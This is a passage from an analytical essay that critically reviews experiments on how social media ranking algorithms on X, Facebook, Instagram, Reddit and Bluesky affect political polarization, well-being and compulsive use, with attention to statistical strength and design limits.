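The evidence that the algorithm's effect persists comes from comparing two different groups, one that followed new accounts and another that kept following old ones. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The evidence on following is also weaker than the total sample suggests, because only 556 of the 2,387 people started on the chronological feed. A more direct test would give people the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away, and survey them again a few months later. Researchers could also remove the newly followed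 accounts from half of those people's lists. If those accounts make the effect persist, the political shift should fade faster in that half.

The explanation also doesn't account for users' earlier exposure to the algorithm. The algorithm was the default, so most people who began the experiment on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithm before choosing to switch. If early exposure has lasting effects, it should already have affected them. Perhaps they had seen an older version that promoted different accounts, or had switched away quickly. The experiment measured the effect of returning to the algorithm, which may differ from its effect on someone who has just joined X.

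Differences between the platforms could also explain the studies' conflicting results. About half the posts in the X feeds were political, while political news made up about 6% of the average Facebook feed. Political posts and political news aren't quite the same category, but the gap is so large that X users surely saw much more politics.

### How far the X result reaches

Only 1,206 participants began on the chronological feed, and the whole positive result depends on them. They were a little older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to even out these differences, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. For instance, people who choose to turn off an algorithm may care more about control and may react differently when it comes back.

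The asymmetry is unlikely to be just noise, however. If switching the algorithm off had the opposite effect to switching it on, the combined index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. It rose by 0.02 instead, and with over 3,700 people in that part of the experiment, the margin of error was about 0.05 either way.

The individual attitude results are less secure. The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The P values were 0.007 for Ukraine, 0.016 for policy priorities and 0.026 for the Trump investigations. A strict way to allow for running several tests is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests. Three attitude measures tested in two directions make six tests, so the threshold is about 0.008, and only the Ukraine result passes. To address this, the team combined all the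 policy and news questions into one index, which gave a P value of 0.004. This is fairly convincing evidence that at least some attitudes moved to the right, but the separate estimates for each topic deserve less confidence. Even for the index, the true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.04 SD.

There doesn't seem to be a published replication yet. Outside experts consulted for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the design, but several warned against applying the result to other countries, platforms or years. A later audit suggests that the feed hasn't changed drastically. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, along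 with more political and right-leaning posts. The audit measured only content, so it can't confirm the effect on opinions.

### The objective or the owner?

Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began. If he or his staff had deliberately tilted the feed toward conservatives, the study would mainly be evidence about the power of media owners rather than optimizers. It would be more relevant to the argument about narrow AI if nobody chose the tilt and it came from maximizing engagement.

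Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, favored the second explanation. He argued that the algorithm promotes whatever is most engaging, that this happened to be conservative content in the United States in 2023, and that the change in attitudes may be a by-product. Some evidence supports this. Before Musk bought Twitter, Huszár and colleagues found that it amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes research suggesting that X shows users posts they disagree with because users reply to argue, and that this affects left-leaning users the most. An algorithm that counts angry replies as engagement could therefore send conservative posts to liberals without being instructed to.

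In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the algorithm raised the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points and from conservative activists by 2.8, yet people who switched to it started following only the conservative ones. So the political direction of the effect depended partly on how users responded, not just on what the algorithm promoted. One possible reason is that Twitter's older users already followed the liberal activists they liked.

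Most of the evidence for the owner's influence comes from later. A researcher who later wrote *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* for The News Minute studied engagement on X around July 13, 2024, when Musk endorsed Trump. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, far more than for other accounts, and right-leaning accounts in general gained visibility. An endorsement on the day of an assassination attempt would attract attention anyway, so this doesn't prove that anyone adjusted the ranking. Theo Serlin, a political economist at King's College London, told Straight Arrow News that people who had used Twitter before Musk bought it became more conservative relative to people who hadn't (*Social media like X changes your politics whether you want it to*). His research did not separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of everything else that changed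 under Musk.

We can't tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right, because it switched the whole algorithm on or off, including its objective, filters and any special treatment of particular accounts. To find out, a researcher would need to run X's system with only the engagement score and compare it with the full version.

The experiment also doesn't establish harm. A conservative reader might think that participants' views had improved, and the team found no significant effect on their wellbeing. People of any politics could object that a company's ranking formula shouldn't move public opinion in any direction without people realizing it, but that objection is about unaccountable influence and has little to do with the polarization that Russell described.

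### What individual experiments can't detect

Both experiments compare people who see different feeds but live in the same society, so they don't measure effects that ranking has on everyone at once.

Suppose that, on a platform with only a chronological feed, 10% of politicians' posts are attacks on their opponents. The platform then introduces ranking, attacks do well, and politicians respond by posting more of them, until they make up 30% of their posts. Researchers then assign some users to the ranked feed, which moves attacks toward the top so that they make up 36% of what those users see. The other users get a chronological feed, where 30% of the posts are attacks. Suppose also that a person's hostility toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, equals 40 plus half the percentage of attacks in her feed.

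| Situation | Attacks in her feed | Her hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a ranked feed | 10% | 45 |
| Everyone else has a ranked feed, she doesn't | 30% | 55 |
| Everyone has a ranked feed, including her | 36% | 58 |

The experiment's estimate is the difference between the last two rows, which is 3 points. Introducing ranking raised hostility by 13 points, but 10 of those points affected both groups, so they cancel out in the comparison. Testing a million people instead of a thousand would only make the 3-point estimate more precise.

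Write *Y*(*own*, *others*) for a person's hostility, with 1 for a ranked feed and 0 for a chronological one. The total effect is then:

*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0) = [*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1)] + [*Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)]

An experiment that switches individual users to a chronological feed estimates how the ranking algorithm affects a person when everyone else's feed stays the same. The society-wide effect cancels out of the comparison because both groups are exposed to it. The users in the chronological group also change other people's feeds a little, but a few thousand people among millions won't change how politicians write.

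Milli and colleagues raise this limitation of the Facebook study, noting that ranking can shape attitudes indirectly by changing what users produce. Clementson (2026) centers his argument on this effect in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*. He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment in which people who post learn which messages spread, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Guess's team recognized a related problem. People on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, and that ranking may have influenced what those friends posted.

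The effect can also reach people who never open X. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's collection that only about 21% of American adults say they use X, but journalists and politicians are very active there and carry arguments from the platform into newspapers and parliaments.

The null result on Facebook can't rule out the kind of harm in the fifth premise, and the 0.12 SD on X isn't the algorithm's total effect. These limits don't show that the society-wide effect is large, or even harmful. If the algorithm ranked clickbait lower and publishers stopped writing it, both groups would benefit, and an experiment would miss that too.

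Some designs could detect it:

- A platform could randomize whole communities instead of individuals, giving everyone in some cities a chronological feed. This would capture changes in how neighbors and local politicians post. National politicians and television would still reach both sets of cities, so a full test might need whole countries, and there are too few of those to detect anything but a large effect.
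- It could vary how many people have the ranked feed, say 10% of users in some regions and 90% in others, and then compare people on the *chronological* feed in both. Their own feeds follow the same rule, so a difference between them would come from everybody else's.
- It could randomize creators, changing how much reach a random group of them gets for hostile posts and watching whether they write fewer. This would test whether ranking changes what people post, but not what the change does to readers.

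All three need the platform's cooperation. Gauthier and colleagues could pay a few thousand volunteers to change a setting, but they couldn't pay everyone in a city to do it. Independent researchers usually have to look for cases where a platform arrived in some places earlier than in others, and those cases show the effect of the whole platform, not of its ranking algorithm.

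## Experiments that change what the ranking favors

Switching off a ranking algorithm changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of those two changes might cancel out. To find out whether one kind of post affects people, researchers have to keep the ranked feed and move only those posts. Until recently, they needed the platform's help to do that.

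### Reordering a live feed from the browser

A browser extension is a small program, such as an ad blocker, that can alter a web page before the user sees it. When somebody opens X in a browser, the page asks X's servers for a batch of posts and displays them in the order they arrive. Researchers can use an extension to step in between:

1. The extension intercepts the batch and sends the text of the posts to the researchers' own server.
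2. Software on that server, usually a language model, scores each post for whatever the researchers are studying.
3. The server sends the posts back in a new order, sometimes with some removed or others added.
4. The page displays the result as if it had come from X.

X's algorithm still picks the batch of posts, and the researchers only edit its output. This extra step slows the feed down, which could make people use it less, so researchers give the control group the same delay. The method works only in a browser, so it doesn't cover the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling.

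### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to change the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The team counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. By this rule, about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds, and 10.6% of all posts, were hostile.

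The study lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three. The team then ran two separate experiments for a week, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

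The table gives differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals for warmth toward the other party. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
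| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

These figures come from the team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Piccardi and colleagues describe a shift of two points in either direction, with no detectable difference between the parties, in the abstract of the version *Science* published a year later. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only while people were using the feed, and the groups did not differ significantly when the team asked about emotions again at the end.

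The intervals for the final survey barely exclude zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are much stronger, because the team predicted opposite changes in two separate groups and found both. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of both results being that far in the predicted directions would be about 1 in 3,000.

The effect sizes are harder to interpret. The first intervention took away nearly ten hostile posts in every hundred and the second added only two or three, yet feelings moved by about the same amount. This may be noise, since the true effects could be anywhere from a fraction of a degree to more than four. Or each inserted post may have done more damage. The inserted posts all came from the reader's own side, whereas the demoted posts included attacks on the reader's party.

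This experiment is the best evidence so far that the order of posts in a feed affects how people feel about their political opponents. It doesn't show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than they would be without it, because it compares X's usual feed with two altered versions that also use engagement ranking.

The participants were also unusual in that they used X in a browser, had at least 5% political content in their feeds, and took part at a heated moment. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, praised the design in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, but pointed out that nobody knows how long the effects last or whether they influence how people vote. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended.

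### Five rankings on three platforms

A week is too short to show whether such effects would last if the feed stayed altered. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for alternative rankings, picked three entries and added two of their own. Google's Jigsaw unit supplied the software for those two and paid part of their cost. The lead researcher works at the Berkeley center that Russell founded.

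The five rankings were:

- **Promote constructive posts.** The extension moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning.
- **Promote constructive and demote toxic posts.** It also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and the like.
- **Challenge stereotypes.** It replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
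- **Diverse approval.** It replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- **Add news.** It inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The effects on affective polarization below are in standard deviations, and the effects on time are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 0.05 level.

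| Ranking | Affective polarization | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Promote constructive, demote toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

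All five rankings reduced polarization slightly. In the pooled analysis the team had planned in advance, they reduced it by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The measure combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. That change was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the true change could be anywhere from zero to about 3 degrees.

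Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees in the earlier X experiment and suggest that the result is replicating. The two results are a little less alike than they look, because the X experiment measured only warmth toward the other party. Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which also narrows if people feel less warmly toward their own. In their experiment, warmth toward the other party seems to have risen about as much as warmth toward people's own party fell, though neither change was significant by itself.

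The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, support for partisan violence, empathy for the other party or knowledge of the news. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. This decline came mainly from the news and stereotype rankings. The news ranking reduced polarization the most, but it also worsened people's experience the most.

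The team registered ten primary outcomes, so the strict correction for multiple tests described earlier would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The fall in polarization, with a P value of about 0.02, would not meet that threshold, but the worsening of people's experience would. The effects of the five rankings agreed in direction, which is somewhat reassuring. However, all five were compared with the same control group, so a chance quirk in that group would have shifted all five results the same way.

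### Who stayed, and how much of their feed changed

Over 250,000 people started the screening survey and 17,095 installed the extension. Only 9,386 of those kept it for at least a week and completed a survey, and 3,739 answered the final one. People in the treatment groups were no more likely to skip the later surveys than people in the control group, so dropout probably didn't cause the effect. It does limit who the effect describes, because those who remained were willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months for about $10, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

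Participants also spent little time with the altered feeds. They had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop or laptop computer, so some people could still do most of their scrolling on their phones, where the feeds were unchanged. The extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms. Participants in the X experiment averaged almost 44 minutes a day on X alone, because the researchers had asked them to use it daily and only in the browser. Half a year of slightly different feeds for a few minutes a day may be a weaker treatment than one week of very different feeds.

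Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed on every device, and they expect politicians and journalists to write more constructively if constructive posts did better. Both expectations are reasonable, but an experiment on individual users can't test the second.

In a post about the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team contrasts its rankings with one-off treatments, such as watching an advertisement or taking a quiz, which reduce polarization by 5.4 points on average but wear off. The team calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". Six months of data support the weaker claim that an effect can last through several months of continuous use. Nobody surveyed the participants once they no longer had the extension, and a claim of compounding would require evidence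 that the effect grows.

### Interventions that found no effect

Other changes to what people see have had little or no detectable effect on polarization. Stray's team lists several from the 2020 Meta project. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) ranked posts from politically like-minded sources lower on Facebook, and Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts. Neither team detected an effect on polarization, even though Guess's team found that reshares increase the amount of political news people see. In a *PNAS* study, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people slanted recommendations on a mock version of YouTube and found only limited effects on polarization after short exposure.

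Walter Quattrociocchi, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that changing the ideological mix of a feed does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect. A like-minded source can publish both a calm article about taxes and a rant about traitors. If 10 of the 50 like-minded posts in a feed are hostile, demoting 15 of the 50 without regard to tone will remove about 3 hostile posts, and the replacements may be hostile too. The extension on X removed roughly 9 out of 10 hostile posts.

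This would also explain why experiments that show people more content from the other party have had conflicting results. Piccardi and colleagues cite one that reduced polarization and one that increased it. Posts from thoughtful opponents and posts from abusive ones both count as content from the other party.

The explanation is incomplete, because the news ranking in the six-month experiment reduced polarization without removing any hostile posts. The platforms also differ in that Facebook has far fewer political posts than X, which limits the effect of reranking them.

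Some of the disagreement may be due to imprecise measurement. An experiment with a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way would usually fail to detect a true effect of 0.03 SD. Liu's result is weak evidence about long exposure because opinions may need more than a short session to change.

### Does engagement depend on hostility?

If hostile posts make people more hostile, a feed that maximizes engagement will do harm whenever it selects them. It will select them when they get more engagement than the posts they would displace.

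Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2022) tested whether toxic content increases engagement by using a browser extension to hide toxic posts at random. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that it does. Toxic posts could get more replies just because they tend to be about subjects people argue over anyway. Hiding them at random is a better test than looking for a correlation, because the subjects people care about stay the same.

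In the preprint on the X experiment, however, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is compatible with the finding on toxicity, because a post can be toxic without partisan hostility, such as an insult about football, or hostile in a partisan way without being toxic, such as a polite call to overturn an election.

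Engagement ranking can increase the share of hostile political posts in a feed even if it doesn't favor them over moderate ones, because it can increase the share of political posts overall. Suppose that 20% of a feed would be political without ranking and 32% is political with it. If a third of political posts are hostile in both cases, their share of the feed rises from 6.7% to 10.7%. In this indirect sense, Gayo Avello is right that the study links hostile content to greater engagement.

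William Brady and colleagues tested an engagement ranking directly in a randomized experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network where outsiders can supply their own feeds, and published it in *Nature* in May 2026. According to reader's notes titled *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the weight of politically extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* reports that people on the engagement feed saw 57.3% more political posts after the election than people on the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the engagement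 ranking also amplified toxic political content, while the third feed reduced it without spoiling people's experience of the platform.

The experiment on X's algorithm couldn't show whether the tilt of the feed came from its objective or its owner. Brady's team built its own engagement ranking, so no owner could have adjusted it to promote political anger. The team's result is therefore good evidence that ranking by engagement is enough to increase angry political content in a feed.

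Laboratory work suggests how a feed's effects might spread beyond the people who see it. In four studies with 7,295 participants, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* compared ways of ranking posts on a simulated network. Engagement ranking led people to overestimate how often others post moralizing, emotional content that favors their own side, and those who overestimated it more intended to post more of it themselves. An alternative ranking designed to bridge divides reduced this content but made people underestimate how common some of it was. If people acted on these intentions, their posts could change what others see, but intentions in a simulation are weak evidence of actual behavior.

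### What a less hostile feed costs a platform

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, posts, replies, likes or reposts in either experiment. They concluded that any effect on engagement would probably be small. Their own figures leave more room for doubt:

| Share of viewed posts | Control | Fewer hostile posts | Control | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
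| Liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |
| Reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

When hostile posts were demoted, likes per post viewed were 16% lower and reposts were 38% lower. When hostile posts were added, likes were 22% higher and reposts doubled. None of these differences is statistically significant, but a company that counts a gain of 0.01% as a success would want a much larger sample before accepting that the loss of engagement from demotion was small.

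A week may also be too short to measure the full effect of a ranking change. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) describes a 2018 Facebook experiment with a chronological feed in which time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days but was still falling. In the three-month experiments of 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These results show that people take time to adjust, but they don't measure what a platform would lose by demoting one kind of post, because the experiments removed engagement ranking altogether.

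The six-month experiment gave them that time, and the result was mixed. Stray's team reports that its rankings cut active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.2 on Reddit (about 11%), and raised it by 0.32 on X (about 11%). The drop on Facebook is what we would expect if the company had already tuned the feed to keep people there, because almost any change would then make it less effective at that. On X, four of the five rankings increased the time people spent, which shouldn't happen if the feed was already tuned for time on the site.

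These averages may be unreliable. On every platform, the supplement to Stray and colleagues has almost exactly the same figures for all five rankings together as for the two that promote constructive posts, so one set is probably there by mistake. A simple average of the five separate effects gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes a day on X, and losses of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

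Before the rankings changed, the treated participants were also spending about a minute a day more on Facebook than the control group and about a minute less on X. The analysis compares changes over time, so if everyone's use later fell by a third, the treated group's daily use would fall by about 0.3 minutes more than the control group's on Facebook and 0.3 minutes less on X, even if the rankings had no effect. The starting differences are small enough to be chance. They could account for some of the pattern, but they wouldn't explain the fall on Reddit or why the diverse approval ranking had the opposite effect on X.

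If the gain on X is real, it is evidence that X's feed is not a near-perfect optimizer of time spent. A few academics using a language model would have increased that time, even though they could only rearrange posts X had already chosen or add some of their own. X may have been optimizing for something else, such as replies, or for use on phones, where the extension couldn't measure anything.

The results suggest that many hostile posts could be replaced with others that are about as engaging, so a platform may not have to choose between its revenue and its users' goodwill toward each other. A ranking formula may still place the hostile post higher for a tiny predicted gain in engagement, or for none, because it has no term for the post's effect on the reader. Milli and colleagues had already found that Twitter's users didn't particularly want the political tweets that its algorithm selected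 for them. This kind of harm results from what the objective leaves out, and a company can reduce it by adding a term for posts' effects on readers, if it is willing to measure them.

### Comparing the effects with the long-term trend

Researchers gauge a two-degree change on a hundred-point scale by comparing it with how fast polarization has been rising. Stray and colleagues say that affective polarization in the United States has increased by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades, so the 1.5-degree reduction in their six-month experiment equals 2.5 years of the increase. With the margin of error, that figure could be anything from zero to five years. Piccardi and colleagues, using a slightly higher yearly rate, calculate that their effects equal about 3 years for the group with fewer hostile posts and 3.6 years for the group with more.

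The comparison is useful for judging the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that ranking caused the trend. News from reliable outlets might reduce hostility even if that hostility came from cable television or from the parties themselves.

The dates don't fit either, because about half of the 24-degree rise (0.6 degrees a year for forty years) came before Facebook existed. Something else must have caused that half, and that cause may well have continued after Facebook launched.

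The altered feeds are also the wrong comparison for finding out what engagement ranking has caused, because a feed with extra news and fewer insults may be better than both an engagement-ranked feed and a chronological one. The chronological-feed experiments compared engagement ranking with a feed that lacks it, and they detected no effect on affective polarization.

Finally, the experiments measured a one-time drop in polarization, but polarization has been rising every year. If a platform adopted the new ranking and polarization fell by 1.5 degrees but then kept rising by 0.6 degrees a year, it would return to its earlier level in two and a half years. If ranking were driving the trend, replacing it should slow the yearly rise. Detecting that slowdown would take years of surveys and a ranking change that reached most of the country.

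## Evidence on whole platforms: quitting, addiction and roll-outs

Some researchers have studied what happens when people lose or gain access to an entire platform. Their studies can show larger harms than experiments on ranking can, but they can't show that the recommender caused them. Someone who quits Instagram loses its ranking algorithm, but also her friends' photos, the comments on her posts and the notifications, and she gets back the time she spent on the app. If she feels better afterwards, any of these changes could be the reason. The studies could also understate any harm from the recommender, because people who quit lose the pleasure of hearing from friends.

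These studies still matter for the argument about narrow AI, because they indicate roughly how much harm there is to explain.

### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) calls this the largest such study up to then and reports that 580 people deactivated and 1,081 didn't.

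The people who deactivated said they spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their overall well-being index rose by 0.09 SD. They also knew less about the news and moved 0.10 SD closer to the other party on policy issues. Their dislike of the other party's supporters fell by 0.06 SD, which was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

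After the four weeks, the people who had stayed off Facebook used it much less than the control group and put a lower price on having it. Perhaps the month away had weakened a habit, or perhaps they had found out that they could manage without it.

### Six weeks before the 2020 election

Two of the same economists then ran a far larger version as part of the collaboration with Meta that also tested the chronological feed. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results. The team recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. It offered a random 27% $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so that both groups experienced deactivation but their time off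 the platform differed by five weeks.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for happiness, depression and anxiety. The table combines results from the two papers. Effects are in standard deviations, some with 95% confidence intervals, and a positive number for emotional state means that people felt better.

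| Outcome | Quitting Facebook | Quitting Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state | +0.060 | +0.041 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | +0.011 (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Affective polarization | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Disagreement on issues | between −0.04 and +0.04 | between −0.04 and +0.04 |
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |

Only the falls in participation and the effect of quitting Facebook on emotional state were statistically significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes. Participation fell mainly because people who left the platforms posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They were as likely to vote as anyone else.

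The knowledge score combines two effects that partly cancel out, apparently because people learn both true and false things from Facebook. People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by about 0.10 SD. For example, fewer of them knew that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. But they seemed slightly better at rejecting false stories, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, although this gain was not statistically significant after the correction.

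The team describes the effects on polarization as precisely estimated and close to zero, which is fair for each result by itself. But the Facebook and Instagram estimates are nearly identical and come from separate samples, and simply pooling them gives about −0.03 SD, with a margin of error of roughly 0.02. This is only suggestive, because nobody planned the calculation in advance and it picks out one outcome among many. If the effect is real, it equals about a year and a half of the long-term increase in polarization in the United States, which the team puts at 0.021 SD a year. It is also about as large as the effect of the altered rankings that Stray and colleagues tested for six months.

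The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that Facebook's ranking was making individual users much more hostile in those weeks. The results would be compatible with such a large effect only if the rest of the platform was reducing hostility by nearly as much, and there isn't much reason to think it was.

The 2018 study did find an effect on issue polarization. The team suggests the results may differ because people get so much political content from other sources during a presidential election that leaving one platform has little effect, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

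### Where the time went

About a quarter of the 2020 participants let the researchers record which phone apps they used, so the researchers didn't have to rely on these participants' memory. In this group, quitting Facebook cut time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but total app time by only 9 minutes, because about three quarters of the freed time went to other apps. Quitting Instagram didn't measurably reduce total app time.

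Participants who left Instagram spent more time on TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Twitter, most of which had their own recommenders, so the experiment compared Instagram with those alternatives. If every ranked feed made people equally miserable, switching from one to another would have no effect on their emotional state. The small effects in the experiment are therefore evidence about how Facebook and Instagram differ from other platforms, and much weaker evidence about how people would feel without recommenders.

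The effects are small by most standards. An improvement of 0.060 SD would move somebody from the 50th percentile of emotional state to just above the 52nd. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness training improve well-being by 0.27 SD on average, so the effect of leaving Facebook was a little over a fifth as large. That still isn't negligible, because millions of people could leave for free.

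The effects also differed by group. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 improved most. The team had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory, though worries about Instagram's effect on young women were common long before the analysis.

Heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light users, even though quitting reduced their use more. The benefit also did not clearly depend on how involved people were in politics, which is some evidence that it didn't come just from escaping an unpleasant election.

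Both papers have an unusually obvious selection problem. Meta invited more than 13 million people, and under 1% of them completed the study. Those who did were willing to give up a platform for $25 a week. People who depend on Instagram to keep in touch with family would probably have refused, and they might have felt worse without it.

### Measuring addiction

People who are happier without a product may still use it exactly as much as they intend to. Addiction means using it more than they would choose to in advance. If that is true of social media users, it bears directly on the third premise, because the feed's objective then departs from a standard set by the users' own earlier choices.

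In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) follow other economists in treating addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, while a self-control problem means that she uses it more than she had planned. They measured the two separately in 2020, with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

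To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Once the payments stopped, people without a habit should have returned immediately to their old level. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, during the three paid weeks. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

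To measure self-control problems, they gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people could not immediately override a limit they had reached. Someone who always uses her phone as much as she intends has no reason to lock herself out of it. Yet 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept those limits to the end of the experiment, without being paid to. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool.

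People knew about their habits but did little or nothing about them. They learned about the bonus three weeks before it started, and they correctly predicted that it would lower their use after it ended. Someone who acted on that prediction would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down only about 12% as much as such a person would have, and possibly not at all. They also slightly underestimated their future use of the apps, by about 6 minutes a day, even after the researchers had reminded them of their recent use.

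People usually quote this work's estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because it includes the later use that each lapse causes through habit. The bonus results show roughly how this adds up. About a third of the original reduction remained over the next three weeks, and about a fifth over the three weeks after that. Suppose that self-control problems add 22 minutes of daily use in every three-week period, and that habit carries extra use forward at the same rate. The extra daily use in each period is then 22 minutes, plus about 7 left over from the previous period, about 5 from the one before, and so on. If the leftovers keep shrinking at the same pace, the total is about 42 minutes. The full model, which makes other assumptions as well, gives 48.

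By the same logic, though, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as old habits faded. It shrank slightly instead, which the team thinks could reflect some loss of motivation. That may be the reason, but the 31% still depends on a model, unlike the 16%, which was measured directly. The 31% could also be too low, because the model assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, and they probably didn't.

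The effect also varies widely around the average. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% figure shows that a large part of people's use of these apps is use they had decided against. A ranking model that predicts how long someone will look at a post doesn't distinguish time they regret from time they planned. The figure doesn't measure the effect of recommenders, though, because the experiment didn't alter any feeds and web browsers were one of the six apps.

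### The case against calling it addiction

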